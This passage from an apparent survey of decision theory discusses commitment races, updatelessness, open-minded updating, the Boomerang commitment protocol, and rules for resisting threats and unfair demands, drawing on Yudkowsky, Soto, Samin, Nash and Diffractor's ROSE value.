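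Despite these doubts, Kokotajlo was fairly hopeful. He suggested giving an agent a built-in constraint against being exploited, such as a test that it applies to every plan it considers. Anger at a murderer is similar, since it works as a commitment to revenge that people don't choose to make. DiGiovanni doubted that such a constraint would be robust, because others could adopt rigid constraints against compromising. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, although it can still get hurt. He accepted that resisting may not be worth it if enough others are already committed to hurting anyone who resists.

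### What might favour one side

Threats differ in how much the threatener loses by carrying them out, and this can break the symmetry. If a share *x* of targets will refuse no matter what, the Baron expects 10(1 − *x*) − 100*x* from threatening regardless. That is positive only when *x* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a few stubborn targets are enough to deter him. The crime boss gains 20 from a payment and loses only 1 by carrying out his threat, so he is deterred only if *x* reaches 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

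In the blackmail letter case, a blackmailer has no reason to become firm if more than two thirds of targets refuse. While firm blackmailers are rare, refusing remains the best policy against blackmailers who predict well. If most targets pay, becoming firm is profitable, and once enough blackmailers are firm, paying becomes the best policy too. Either situation can sustain itself, so early habits may matter a great deal. Kokotajlo thinks the initial habits of people and AIs will help, because neither is likely to begin as a pure consequentialist, and bullies do badly among agents that fight back or gang up on them.

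Fair demands may also have an advantage over aggressive ones. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of agents will accept a demand that treats both sides alike. Evolution tends to favour a preference for such demands. He doesn't think this rules out an agent with unusual values that has little fear of conflict and expects to gain a lot by exploiting others.

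Targets might also help each other by sharing the losses of anyone who refuses, or by punishing the blackmailer together. In Armstrong's example, the Countess's brother, the Archduke, can threaten to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. But this protects her only if the Baron takes the threat as fixed and adapts to it.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a three-player game whose outcome depends on the order of commitments. Player A threatens to hand the decision to player C, whose choice will hurt player B, unless B commits to the move A wants. The threat works if C commits last, but C can nullify it with a threat of her own if she commits before A and B. Timing also matters for an alliance of blackmail targets, which needs to form before the blackmailers settle on their policies.

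Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay to free someone they love, yet kidnapping for ransom is not a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. This suggests that a powerful ally can protect people who would give in to threats, but it gives little reassurance where no authority is stronger than the threateners. Threateners can cooperate too, for example by helping each other carry out threats so that future targets take them seriously.

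Agents can agree more easily before they know which role they will have. A victim who pays transfers 2 units to the blackmailer, but if the victim refuses, the two lose 11 units between them. An agent equally likely to be in either role therefore gains nothing on average from successful threats and loses from failed ones. If enough agents shared that prior and their choices were closely correlated, an updateless agent would neither make such threats nor pay them. But a crime boss with no secrets of his own has little reason to start from that prior, since he is unlikely to be blackmailed himself.

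Other differences favour the threatener. She can choose when to act, as the boss did when he recorded his video before the mayor took office. She can also choose her targets. If she can tell who is flexible, she can ignore everyone who would refuse and still profit from the few who give in.

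## How much an updateless agent should learn before it commits

An agent in a commitment race gains by fixing its policy while it still knows little, but a policy chosen with so little knowledge may be a bad one. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this trade-off can't be removed in general. Learning usually helps an agent choose well, but once its choice depends on what it learns about another agent, the other agent can influence that choice by changing what there is to learn.

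If a driver in Chicken yields whenever she sees the other car coming straight at her, anyone who knows this has a reason to drive at her. Kokotajlo pointed out that she can lose in the same way just by predicting what the other driver will do.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information. It reacts to news as its past self would have wanted, so it can learn anything and, at worst, act as if it hadn't. It could regret learning something only if someone acted against their own interests to punish it for learning. Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured updateless agents as scared of learning. He restated the trade-off as a question of which later choices should depend on which information. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Yudkowsky's point holds, but a policy chosen using a poor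 prior can still be bad.

An updateless agent gains nothing by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. Suppose Alice studies Bob, finds that he will stand firm whatever she does, and then has to decide whether to act on this finding. If she considers what she found, she will see that ignoring it means a crash, so she will yield, and Bob could have predicted that. If she decides without considering what she found, she could have made the same decision before studying him.

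Agents can still take a position between the extremes by letting their choices depend on some facts and not on others. With three facts there are eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. Some of these can't be ranked, since an agent that ignores only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the second. A real agent can't list every fact it might learn, so it would have to commit to a rule for deciding which ones to ignore. A crude rule is easy to predict but will misclassify many facts. A sophisticated rule might use a copy of the agent's own reasoning to inspect each fact, but reading a fact may sway the copy's judgment about whether to ignore it.

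### Uncertainty about mathematics

The same trade-off applies to facts an agent could work out without observing anything. Suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so paying is still the better policy. If it then calculates that the digit is even, the odd case becomes a mathematical contradiction, and an agent that updates on its calculations refuses to pay.

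The agent may have other uses for the digit. If it knew that its only other use would be to answer a quiz show question, it could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and ignoring it in the mugging. Soto's difficulty arises because agents usually can't foresee which situations they will face or which facts will matter in them.

This problem arises far more often in bargaining than with pi. If Bob is a program, his behavior is a mathematical fact, and Alice learns about it whenever she simulates him or reasons about his incentives. If she ignores the results of coin tosses but updates on her own calculations, she can therefore still yield because she has worked out that Bob will stand firm.

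A logically updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before doing the relevant calculations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply these, because it requires certainty about every theorem from the start. A logical inductor does supply them, by assigning probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or refuted and improving them as it runs. It runs a growing collection of simple programs that bet on mathematical statements, and uses the market prices as its probabilities. It sets these prices so that no program can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. For a distant digit of pi, it learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent until it can do better. The procedure is computable but extremely slow.

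An agent could take its prior from an early stage of a logical inductor and choose the policy that looks best at that stage. Soto and Demski built a framework along these lines. *Martín Soto CV* lists a 2023 technical report on logically updateless decision-making, written with Demski and Alex Appel. According to Soto, the framework still left exactly what to update on as a free parameter. A prior from a very early stage may contain absurd beliefs about how others bargain, but by a late stage the agent may have worked out what they will do and lost the advantage of not responding to it.

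An earlier attempt used a different kind of procedure. *Universal inductors* proposes building a logically updateless version of Dai's theory from a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. The hope was that such an inductor would remain uncertain about distant digits of pi if it wasn't given the mathematical theory behind them. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why it doesn't. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, while a string that matches pi for a long time and then differs takes a longer description. A powerful inductor given enough digits will therefore predict the rest correctly.

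*Doubts about Updatelessness* takes this as a reason to question the goal. To predict what an agent would do if a digit of pi were different, the predictor has to imagine false mathematics, and it isn't clear how much to falsify. The agent may calculate pi by several methods, some of them disguised, and one false digit would eventually affect all of mathematics. If the predictor alters only the obvious calculations, an agent that uses an obscure method can notice the inconsistency, conclude that it is inside a prediction, and agree to pay because no real money is at stake there. Another agent with the same policy but a more familiar method would be fooled and refuse. The first agent would then receive the reward and the second wouldn't, only because they calculate pi differently.

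The same post also gives a result about when to learn. A predictor will pay the agent 2 dollars if a hidden bit is 1 and the agent would have handed over 1 dollar had it been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit 75 per cent of the time. Whether the agent should look depends on what the predictor assumes about the clue when she imagines that the bit is 0.

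| Policy | She keeps the clue as it really was | She always imagines a clue of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pay only if the clue is 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

If the predictor keeps the real clue, the agent gains by using it, because paying is a bad bet after a clue of 0. If she always imagines a clue of 0, an agent that refuses after that clue never receives the 2 dollars, yet it still pays when a clue of 1 turns out to be misleading. In general, the agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed and then choose a policy.

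In Chicken, this means that a driver should find out whether the road is icy, since the other driver can't change that in response to her policy. He may, however, change whether he commits to standing firm. The rule is the best guidance available on what to update on, but to apply it, an agent first needs to know how others are predicting its behavior, which is itself information about them.

### Possibilities the agent hadn't thought of

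A prior can also be bad because it leaves out a possibility. An agent is uncertain about a possibility that it has considered and given some probability, and unaware of one that has never occurred to it. For example, someone playing a board game might discover halfway through that the game has a rule she had never heard of. An AI that commits early might be unaware of an idea of fairness that its future bargaining partners hold.

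*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for an updateless agent to respond when it becomes aware of a possibility it had not considered. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset if it had known of that possibility. It then switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan. The open-minded agent's revision differs from ordinary updating because it adds the missing possibility without adjusting the agent's probabilities to fit what it has observed.

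Their main example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver perfectly predicts Alice's policy and then moves first. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal driver swerves if he predicts that she would drive on whatever he does, and otherwise drives on. A "crazy" driver always drives on. If *p* is her prior probability that he is crazy, driving on whatever he does is worth −10*p* and swerving when he drives on is worth −1, so swerving is better when *p* is above one tenth.

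Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy drivers. She adopts the policy of driving on regardless and expects to get 0. The other driver then comes straight at her, which she thought could not happen, and the possibility that he is crazy occurs to her. What she does next depends on the probability she thinks she should have given it from the start:

| Revised prior that he is crazy | Value of driving on | Value of swerving | Open-minded choice |
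|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Drive on |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

In the first row, Alice drives on and crashes, because only a crazy driver would have defied her policy. An updateful agent would swerve whatever its prior, since −1 is better than −10. So an open-minded agent still accepts losses for the sake of its policy, but no longer because of an oversight.

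Alice's open-mindedness leaves her worse off against a normal driver if her revised prior is above 10 per cent. He can foresee that driving at her will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he does it. She gets −1, and a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to the old plan whenever revising it would expose the agent to this kind of exploitation. In this game that version always drives on, and at a revised prior of 50 per cent its policy is worth −5. Macé and colleagues prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit.

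In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that in an adversarial game, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice thinks she may be missing something, he argued, she should allow for that in her original probabilities and then stick to her choice. The reply was that she should reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, but when she does think of one, she still has to choose between the judgements of her less aware and more aware selves. In the example, an Alice who had known about crazy drivers from the start and given them a 50 per cent chance would also have swerved, and a normal driver would have taken advantage of that, so the open-minded Alice loses no more to him than the fully aware Alice would have.

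Kokotajlo raised a harder objection in the same discussion. If acting crazy makes others take crazy opponents seriously, agents will race to act crazy, and the commitment race will start again. He compared Alice to someone who gives in to threats and would have wanted to give in if she had foreseen them. The post's defenders replied that others have an incentive to tell the agent only things it would have wanted to know at the outset. They also said that such an agent has less reason to avoid thinking before it commits, since its more aware self will judge the policy either way. Kokotajlo agreed that an opponent might find it harder to change Alice's revised prior than her ordinary beliefs, but he doubted that this would solve the whole problem. That seems fair, because a bluffer gains nothing if Alice already had the possibility in mind but can still profit from being the first to show it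 to her.

Much also depends on how the agent sets the revised prior. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities the agent already knew about. This rule doesn't say how much probability to give the new possibility, and whether Alice swerves depends on that probability. Critics add that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities too, in which case their ratios should change.

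Demski defends open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with a mugging that repeats. The predictor asks for money every week, each time based on the same coin toss. Under the original prior, the calculation is the same every week, so a strictly updateless agent keeps paying even though it knows the coin landed heads. Becoming aware of new possibilities wouldn't stop it, because it knew from the start that the coin might land heads. But a comment under the post explains that the original proposal also allowed an agent to revise its prior by reflecting on how priors ought to be set. This would give the agent a way to stop paying, but it would also make its commitments harder to predict, because others would have to guess where its reflections will lead.

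Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded to reduce computation, to protect itself from later beliefs that it now rejects, or because others respond better to a fixed policy. The last reason could bring back the pressure to commit early, since a policy that can't change is easier for an opponent to simulate.

### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol tries to reduce the damage from hasty commitments by changing the rules for making them. It takes its name from a driver in a game of Chicken whose discarded steering wheel comes back to her, giving her one chance to catch it. The protocol needs a shared system that records when each commitment was announced, such as a blockchain or an international body. It works in four steps:

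1. An agent announces a commitment, which isn't binding for a fixed period.
2. During that period, it submits a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw the commitment. The seal is a cryptographic code that fixes the decision without revealing it.
3. When the period ends, the agent reveals the decision, and the system checks it against the code.
4. A decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's period ends first.

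Suppose the period is one minute and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to driving on at 0:01. Bob hasn't noticed and makes the same commitment at 0:02. Without the protocol, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice confirms", because his period ends after hers. Alice has no such option, and she confirms. When both have revealed their decisions, Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

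Neither agent can make its commitment credible early by showing the other its sealed decision, because anyone who learns the decision before the period ends may cancel the commitment. An additional rule lets an earlier agent make its decision depend on a later agent's commitment, if the later agent offers this. Bob could then propose that they both stop and that he declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

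The protocol makes it less likely that two agents will make conflicting commitments because neither saw the other's in time. It also stops them from racing to end the waiting period. But it rewards whoever announces first, so the initial race to announce remains and may intensify. The protocol can also create a race to submit a sealed decision, since an agent that submits quickly appears unlikely to withdraw. The proposed remedy is to forbid early submissions. Bob can still confirm unconditionally, hoping that Alice will be too frightened to do the same or that he will gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

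The commenter who objected to open-minded agents raised the same objection to this protocol. An agent that can withdraw makes a weaker commitment, so agents would be tempted to commit outside the system. They might also announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it for them, keeping the secret needed to prove that the sealed version matches. According to the proposal, the hardest part is probably getting everyone to use the system. Updateless agents would make this harder, because they can follow a fixed policy without announcing or registering anything. The protocol can restrain them only if others have no other way to read their policies.

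### Would capable agents settle on the same answer?

Some of Soto's critics think good design could make the trade-off harmless. One suggested that an agent could detect when it was about to mishandle information and correct its policy in advance, so that knowing more would never leave it worse off. Soto replied that guaranteeing this in every case would require complete updatelessness, with all the dangers of a prior the agent can never revise.

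Another critic would have an agent update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money in muggings based on digits of pi, which the critic was willing to accept. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated. He also worried that other agents might not adopt the same rule and would exploit those that did.

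Soto thought there was a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligent agents would converge on one well-defined degree of updatelessness. The agents may start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converge. Greater intelligence might not solve this. A smarter Go player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Likewise, smarter bargainers get better both at cooperating and at taking advantage of each other.

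Competition might favour a particular degree of updatelessness, but Soto found it unclear which. An agent that always stands firm bets heavily on its prior. He compared it to a gambler who maximises expected wealth and goes broke sooner than one who limits his stakes. Updateful agents avoid most crashes, but they may lose their resources to anyone who exploits their willingness to adapt.

He was more optimistic about particular cases than about a general solution. Most thinking is probably safe, and agents might discover which kinds are safe before a race tempts them to stop thinking. A researcher who writes as Diffractor had unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies can do well in the long run if few facts are harmful to learn. If developers saw an early AI about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it ideas they already trusted to be safe, such as safe Pareto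 improvements, which change a game without leaving any player worse off.

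## Answering unfair demands with a probability of refusal

An agent that receives an unfair demand can give in some of the time and refuse the rest, refusing often enough to make the demand unprofitable. Yudkowsky relied on this idea when he argued that sensible agents would not enter commitment races.

Suppose two people are dividing 10 dollars and the responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer demands *D* for herself and the responder accepts with probability *p*, she expects *pD*. Asking for more than 5 gains her nothing as long as

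$$pD \le 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p \le \frac{5}{D}.$$

The responder therefore accepts a demand for 6 with a probability slightly below five sixths, or about 83 per cent, because at exactly five sixths the proposer would be indifferent between asking for 5 and asking for 6. Yudkowsky would widen this margin as the demand grows. If the responder accepts a demand for 6 with probability 82 per cent and a demand for 7 with probability 69 per cent, the proposer expects 4.92 from the first and 4.83 from the second.

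A responder who refuses every demand for more than 5 dollars out of 10 also deters such demands, but gets nothing when a proposer makes one anyway. One reader of Samin's post on giving in to threats suggested accepting in proportion to the offer, so that the responder accepts an offer of 4 dollars with a probability of 40 per cent. The proposer then does best by offering the fair split of 5, but the responder rejects even that offer half the time.

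| Proposer demands | Yudkowsky's rule: chance of accepting | Responder expects | Proportional rule: chance of accepting | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 10% | 0.10 |

Yudkowsky's rule is the most lenient one possible, because a responder who accepted any of these demands more often would make it profitable.

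Once the proposer has demanded 6 dollars, an updateful responder always accepts the remaining 4. An updateless responder can refuse one time in six, and it applies the same rule even if the proposer has committed to the demand or is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock's expected payoff is 9 dollars against an agent that adapts to it and just under 5 against an agent that follows the rule.

### From unfair offers to threats

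In 2024 Samin extended the rule to other games. The agent works out a fair outcome and tries to agree on it. If the other side insists on something better for itself, the agent gives in just rarely enough that insisting doesn't pay. Suppose the other side gains *G* when the agent gives in, loses *L* when it doesn't, and would get *F* from the fair outcome. The condition is

$$pG - (1-p)L \le F, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le \frac{F+L}{G+L}.$$

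In the earlier game of Chicken, the payoffs are 5 for winning, −1 for yielding and −100 for each driver in a crash. Tossing a fair coin to decide who yields gives each driver an expected payoff of 2. If one driver commits to standing firm and the other yields with probability *p*, the aggressor's expected payoff is 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*). This is at most 2 when *p* is at most 102/105, so the other driver can yield about 97 per cent of the time and still leave the aggressor no better off than with the coin toss.

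The same formula gives very different answers for the threats in earlier sections, because the fair outcome there is no threat at all, which makes *F* zero.

| Case | Highest safe chance of giving in | Target's expected loss at that chance | Loss from always giving in | Loss from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 97% | 3.8 | 1 | 100 |
| The Baron and the Countess | 91% | 18.2 | 10 | 100 |
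| The blackmail letter | 33% | 7.3 | 2 | 10 |
| The crime boss and the mayor | 5% | 95.7 | 10 | 100 |

The table gives the target's losses when its policy fails to prevent the threat. A one in eleven chance of refusal is enough to deter the Baron, but the mayor has to refuse the crime boss about 95 per cent of the time. Randomising is therefore much better than always refusing when conflict would hurt the threatener badly, but only slightly better when it would hurt the threatener little.

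The policy also requires the other side to know the odds. A driver who yields 97 per cent of the time has a 42 per cent chance of getting through 30 such encounters without a crash, and until she crashes she looks exactly like a driver who always yields. Her reputation would be slow to protect her, and an opponent who could read her policy directly would be much easier to deter. Readers of Samin's post also wondered how an official could admit to gambling with lives. One answer was that nobody has to roll dice, because the decision only has to be unpredictable to the opponent. Another was to publish statistics on past responses to similar situations, which would work for common disputes but not for rare and terrible ones.

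### Threateners who don't respond

Some opponents will make their demand whatever the agent's policy is. Samin would apply the rule to them too, although this lowers the agent's expected payoff each time. For example, a responder facing a proposer locked into demanding 6 dollars expects 3.33 dollars under the rule, compared with 4 dollars from accepting for certain.

How much this matters depends on how common such opponents are. Suppose a share *z* of drivers in Chicken stand firm regardless, and the rest know the agent's policy and respond to it. If the agent always yields, every driver stands firm and the agent loses 1 each time. If it yields 97 per cent of the time, the responsive drivers agree to a coin toss, and its average payoff is 2(1 − *z*) − 3.83*z*. The rule therefore does better than always yielding as long as *z* is below about 51 per cent. By comparison, never yielding does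 better than always yielding only when *z* is below 3 per cent.

With the blackmail letter, refusing two times in three is only a small improvement on always refusing. It is better than always paying if fewer than 27 per cent of blackmailers are unresponsive. For always refusing, the limit is 20 per cent.

This does not settle who will adapt to whom, which was the difficulty in commitment races. The aggressor in Chicken could announce that she will stand firm until the other driver yields every time. If he keeps yielding only 97 per cent of the time, she still averages about 2, as much as from a coin toss, while he loses about 3.8. He would lose 100 if he never yielded, so randomising greatly reduces his loss if she won't adapt.

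### When the agent doesn't know the payoffs

To use the formula, an agent has to know what the other side would gain and lose. Samin recommends refusing outright only if the agent knows nothing about this. With some information, the agent can give in with a probability low enough to be sure that the other side won't gain on average from making the threat.

Suppose the blackmailer gains 2 if the target pays and loses either 1 or 10 if she publishes the letter. If she would lose 10, the target can pay up to 83 per cent of the time and still deter her. If she would lose 1, the limit is 33 per cent. A target that can't tell which is true has to use the lower figure to be sure of deterring her, so it will refuse far more often than necessary if she would in fact lose 10.

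This rule gives a threatener a reason to exaggerate how much conflict would cost her, whereas in ordinary bargaining she wants to seem indifferent to it. If publishing would cost her only 1 but she convinces the target that it would cost 10, he pays 83 per cent of the time and she makes an average profit of 1.50.

The probability of refusal needed also depends on the proposer's alternatives. If each responder refuses a demand for 6 dollars one time in six, a proposer who can try a second responder after the first refuses will get the 6 dollars 35 times in 36, for an expected 5.83 dollars. To hold her expected payoff to 5 dollars, each responder would have to refuse about 41 per cent of the time.

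Responders who always accept an unfair demand have a similar effect when the proposer can't tell whom she is facing. If a tenth of responders always accept a demand for 6, the rest have to lower their acceptance rate from 83 to 81 per cent to make the demand unprofitable on average. If half always accept, the rest have to lower it to 67 per cent. A single responder has little reason to do this, since one person's policy barely affects the average acceptance rate.

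### Two honest ideas of fairness

So far the other side has been an aggressor, but she may sincerely believe that 6 dollars is her fair share. The responder still refuses one time in six, because always accepting would reward people for holding beliefs that favor them. On average this destroys a sixth of the 10 dollars, leaving her with an expected 5 dollars and him with 3.33.

All of that loss comes out of the responder's share. The proposer would have got 5 by asking for 5, so she loses only his small margin by holding to her principles. He can make her share the loss by refusing more often. At an acceptance rate of 75 per cent, she expects 4.50 and he expects 3.

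The waste grows quickly if both players are biased in their own favour. If each considers 6 their own fair share, the responder thinks the proposer deserves 4 and accepts her demand for 6 only two times in three. If each claims 7, more than half of the money is lost on average.

The idea behind the rule is older than its probabilistic form. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky 2013), two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 12 points, and if both defect throughout, each gets 8. The first program will accept only a deal that gives it 14 points and the second program 9. The second should refuse, because otherwise every program that reads its code will offer it the same deal.

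Suppose the first program honestly thinks that a fair result would be 13 for itself and 11 for the other. Yudkowsky argued that they could settle on 11 for the first and 10 for the second. Each then does worse than it would under the other's idea of fairness, so neither has profited from its own idea. His informal principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also ends up worse off than under a fair one. He imagined each side preparing a list of fallback deals, each a little worse for both, and the two sides meeting in the middle.

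In the comments, Armstrong proposed a simpler settlement in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. In the 10-dollar dispute, she gets the 5 he thinks she deserves and he gets the 4 she thinks he deserves. They could get these amounts on average by agreeing to a split of 5.56 and 4.44 that goes ahead only nine times in ten. This gives him more than the 3.33 he expects under the acceptance rule, and her no less.

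The weakness of this settlement is that she gets 5 whatever she calls his fair share, so she could claim that he deserves nothing without losing anything herself. One commenter imagined agents who, between two outcomes that are equally good for them, always choose the one that is worse for everybody else. Even a tiny penalty for each step away from fairness would deter such agents, but Armstrong's version has none. Another commenter worked out that if both sides choose their penalties optimally, the result comes as close to Armstrong's as they like. That leaves a choice between wasting a little more and letting the other side do harm at no loss to itself.

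*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes part of this. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited, though it may include outcomes in which the player exploits others. The players choose an outcome from those in everyone's fair set, such that no player could do better without another doing worse. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an outcome exists if each player can always respond to the others' actions in a way that avoids being exploited, and if these responses vary smoothly.

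In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would get 1 each by cooperating. Each thinks that he should get 1.1 and the other 0.8, and he reduces what he will let the other have by 0.1 for every unit he falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each. Without the penalty they would get 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement. The method takes the fair sets as given, and it doesn't always determine a single outcome. If one player always cooperates and sees nothing unfair in that, every outcome in which he cooperates passes the test.

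Real negotiations have many parts, and one reader feared that small disagreements would add up until the rule was almost as wasteful as never giving in. This can happen if the agent applies the rule to each part separately. With ten parts, a demand for 60 per cent on each, and a refusal on any of them ending the talks, the two sides would reach a deal only 16 per cent of the time. Applying the rule once to the whole package raises this to 83 per cent.

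In the story where Yudkowsky explained the rule, children play the game repeatedly and reject fewer offers as they come to share an idea of what is fair. The same reader asked whether an agent should revise its idea of fairness when others often reject its offers. If it does, others can manipulate that idea by rejecting offers. Samin would allow revision for children learning from other children, but thinks an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't revise, especially not towards an unequal split. Refusing to revise prevents the manipulation, but agents who honestly disagree about fairness will then keep losing value to rejected offers. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, looks for ways to make conflict less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

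### Another offer after the refusal

The 10-dollar game ends when the responder refuses, but in most negotiations the proposer can come back with a better offer. She can exploit a responder who judges each offer separately. She starts by demanding 9 dollars, which he accepts with probability 5/9. If he refuses, she demands 8, and so on down to 5. They always reach a deal, and her expected share is 8.33 of the 10 dollars.

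He might therefore decide that after one refusal he will consider only fair offers. Samin pointed out that she would then demand 9, get it a little more than half the time and otherwise settle for 5, for an average of about 7.20. Samin suggests instead that the responder always reject the opening offer and explain the policy. The responder then bargains until the other side makes its final offer, and randomises only whether to accept that one.

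But it may be hard to tell which offer is final. A seller has a good reason to return with a lower price if another buyer has dropped out or if the seller has learned something new about the goods. The reader who raised this problem saw no policy that would accept such offers without also rewarding people who only pretend to have learned something, and nobody in the discussion produced one. Both sides would gain from reversing a refusal, but a refusal they can reverse doesn't deter much, so the responder needs to commit to refusing here as well.

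### Where the fair share comes from

The rule depends on a fair division that neither it nor updateless decision theory specifies. An updateless responder that is sure the proposer will adapt to its policy can use the same formula with 1 dollar in place of 5, and an equally confident proposer can demand 9. Neither has a reason to stop at 5 based on expected utility alone.

When a reader asked Samin for a version of the theory from which his recommendations would follow mathematically, another reader replied that Yudkowsky had described this as an open problem. In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, hoping that knowing how agents should use it would help people work out the definition. An equal split looks obviously fair when the players are dividing 10 dollars, but most games have no equal split because utilities have no common unit.

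Economists have tried to derive equal division from self-interest. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each bargainer chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks break down. The only equilibrium between two similar players is an even split. As with Yudkowsky's rule, the risk of getting nothing keeps demands down, but in Rasmusen's model nobody has to create that risk on purpose. The model also gives a smaller share to a player who is more averse to risk, which someone concerned with justice might not consider fair.

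### Nash's threat game

Most theories of fair division start from what the two sides would get without a deal and share out the gain from making one. A threat that changes what they would get without a deal can therefore change the fair division. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cover this. An earlier version of the paper (Nash 1950) derives the solution both from a list of properties that a solution ought to have and from a model of the negotiation.

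In Nash's game, each player first chooses a threat that they must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the fallback outcome, and the players divide the gain from reaching an agreement instead. When they can pay each other in money that both value equally, they divide this gain evenly.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 to divide and get nothing without a deal. They take 5 each. Now give Ann a way to make Ben lose 10 at a cost of 1 to herself. If she threatens to use it, the fallback is −1 for her and −10 for him. Reaching a deal worth 10 is then an improvement of 21 over the fallback, and each gets half of it:

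$$\text{Ann: } -1 + 10.5 = 9.5, \qquad \text{Ben: } -10 + 10.5 = 0.5.$$

Ann gains 4.50 from the threat without ever carrying it out. In general, a threatener gains half the difference between what carrying out the threat would cost the target and what it would cost the threatener. If Ann could make Ben lose 100 at the same cost to herself, she would get 54.50 and he would end up 44.50 in debt. Ben's best protection is a weapon of his own. If he can do to her what she can do to him, they each get 5 again, minus whatever they spent on weapons.

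Each player wants the fallback to favor them as much as possible relative to the other. Their interests in choosing threats are therefore directly opposed. Such a contest has a definite value, so Nash's solution gives a single answer where Chicken gives several. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends the approach to more players, with every group choosing a joint threat. When players can make money payments, two conditions lead to a unique settlement closely related to the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what they add to a group as its members join in random order.

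Yudkowsky's rule doesn't protect Ben here if he judges fairness by Nash's bargaining solution, because he would then regard 9.50 as Ann's fair share and accept that demand every time. He needs a standard of fairness that ignores her weapon.

### Diffractor's threat-resistant value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed such a standard, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. It again assumes that the players can pay each other.

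With two players, the calculation starts by giving one of them the initiative. Ann moves first and assumes that Ben will respond with whatever is best for him. Before he does, she can offer to pay him just enough to choose the response that gives the highest total. He ends up no worse off than with his own favourite response, and she keeps the rest. Let *S*<sub>Ann</sub> be the most she can extract in this way over all her possible moves, *S*<sub>Ben</sub> the most he can extract if he has the initiative, and *T* the highest total they can reach together. Then

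$$\text{Ann's value} = \tfrac{1}{2}T + \tfrac{1}{2}(S_{\text{Ann}} - S_{\text{Ben}}),$$

and Ben gets the remainder. This is the average of what she would get in the two orders of play.

To apply the formula to the 10 dollars, suppose that Ann and Ben each name a division and receive the money only if they name the same one. If Ann has the initiative, she can extract all 10 dollars by naming 10 for herself, because Ben can then do no better than 0. Ben could do the same if he had the initiative, so the formula gives them 5 dollars each.

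Ann's weapon doesn't change this. If she uses it regardless of what Ben does, the total falls by 11 and his best payoff falls by 10, so the amount she can extract drops from 10 to 9, and she does better not to use it. In Nash's game the weapon helped her because the solution gave her more when Ben's fallback was worse. Here she profits only from the gap between the highest total and what Ben could get for himself, and hurting him whatever he does doesn't widen that gap.

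Diffractor also found a connection between the ROSE value and Yudkowsky's rule. Each player works out how much the other would be left with if they themselves had the initiative, calls that amount fair, and prevents the other from getting more. The result is bad for both players. If they then equally share the gain from improving on it, they arrive at the ROSE value.

The value is much less resistant to conditional threats. Suppose Ben already has 10 dollars and can keep them or give them to Ann. Without threats, the formula leaves all the money with Ben. Now suppose Ann can hurt him only if he keeps the money, which would again cost him 10 dollars and her 1. Keeping the money is then no better for Ben than giving it away, so the most Ann can extract rises from 0 to 10 dollars. The formula now gives them 5 dollars each, so Ann gains 5 dollars from being able to threaten him.

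| Harm to Ben if he keeps the money | Ann's gain under Nash's solution | Ann's gain under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
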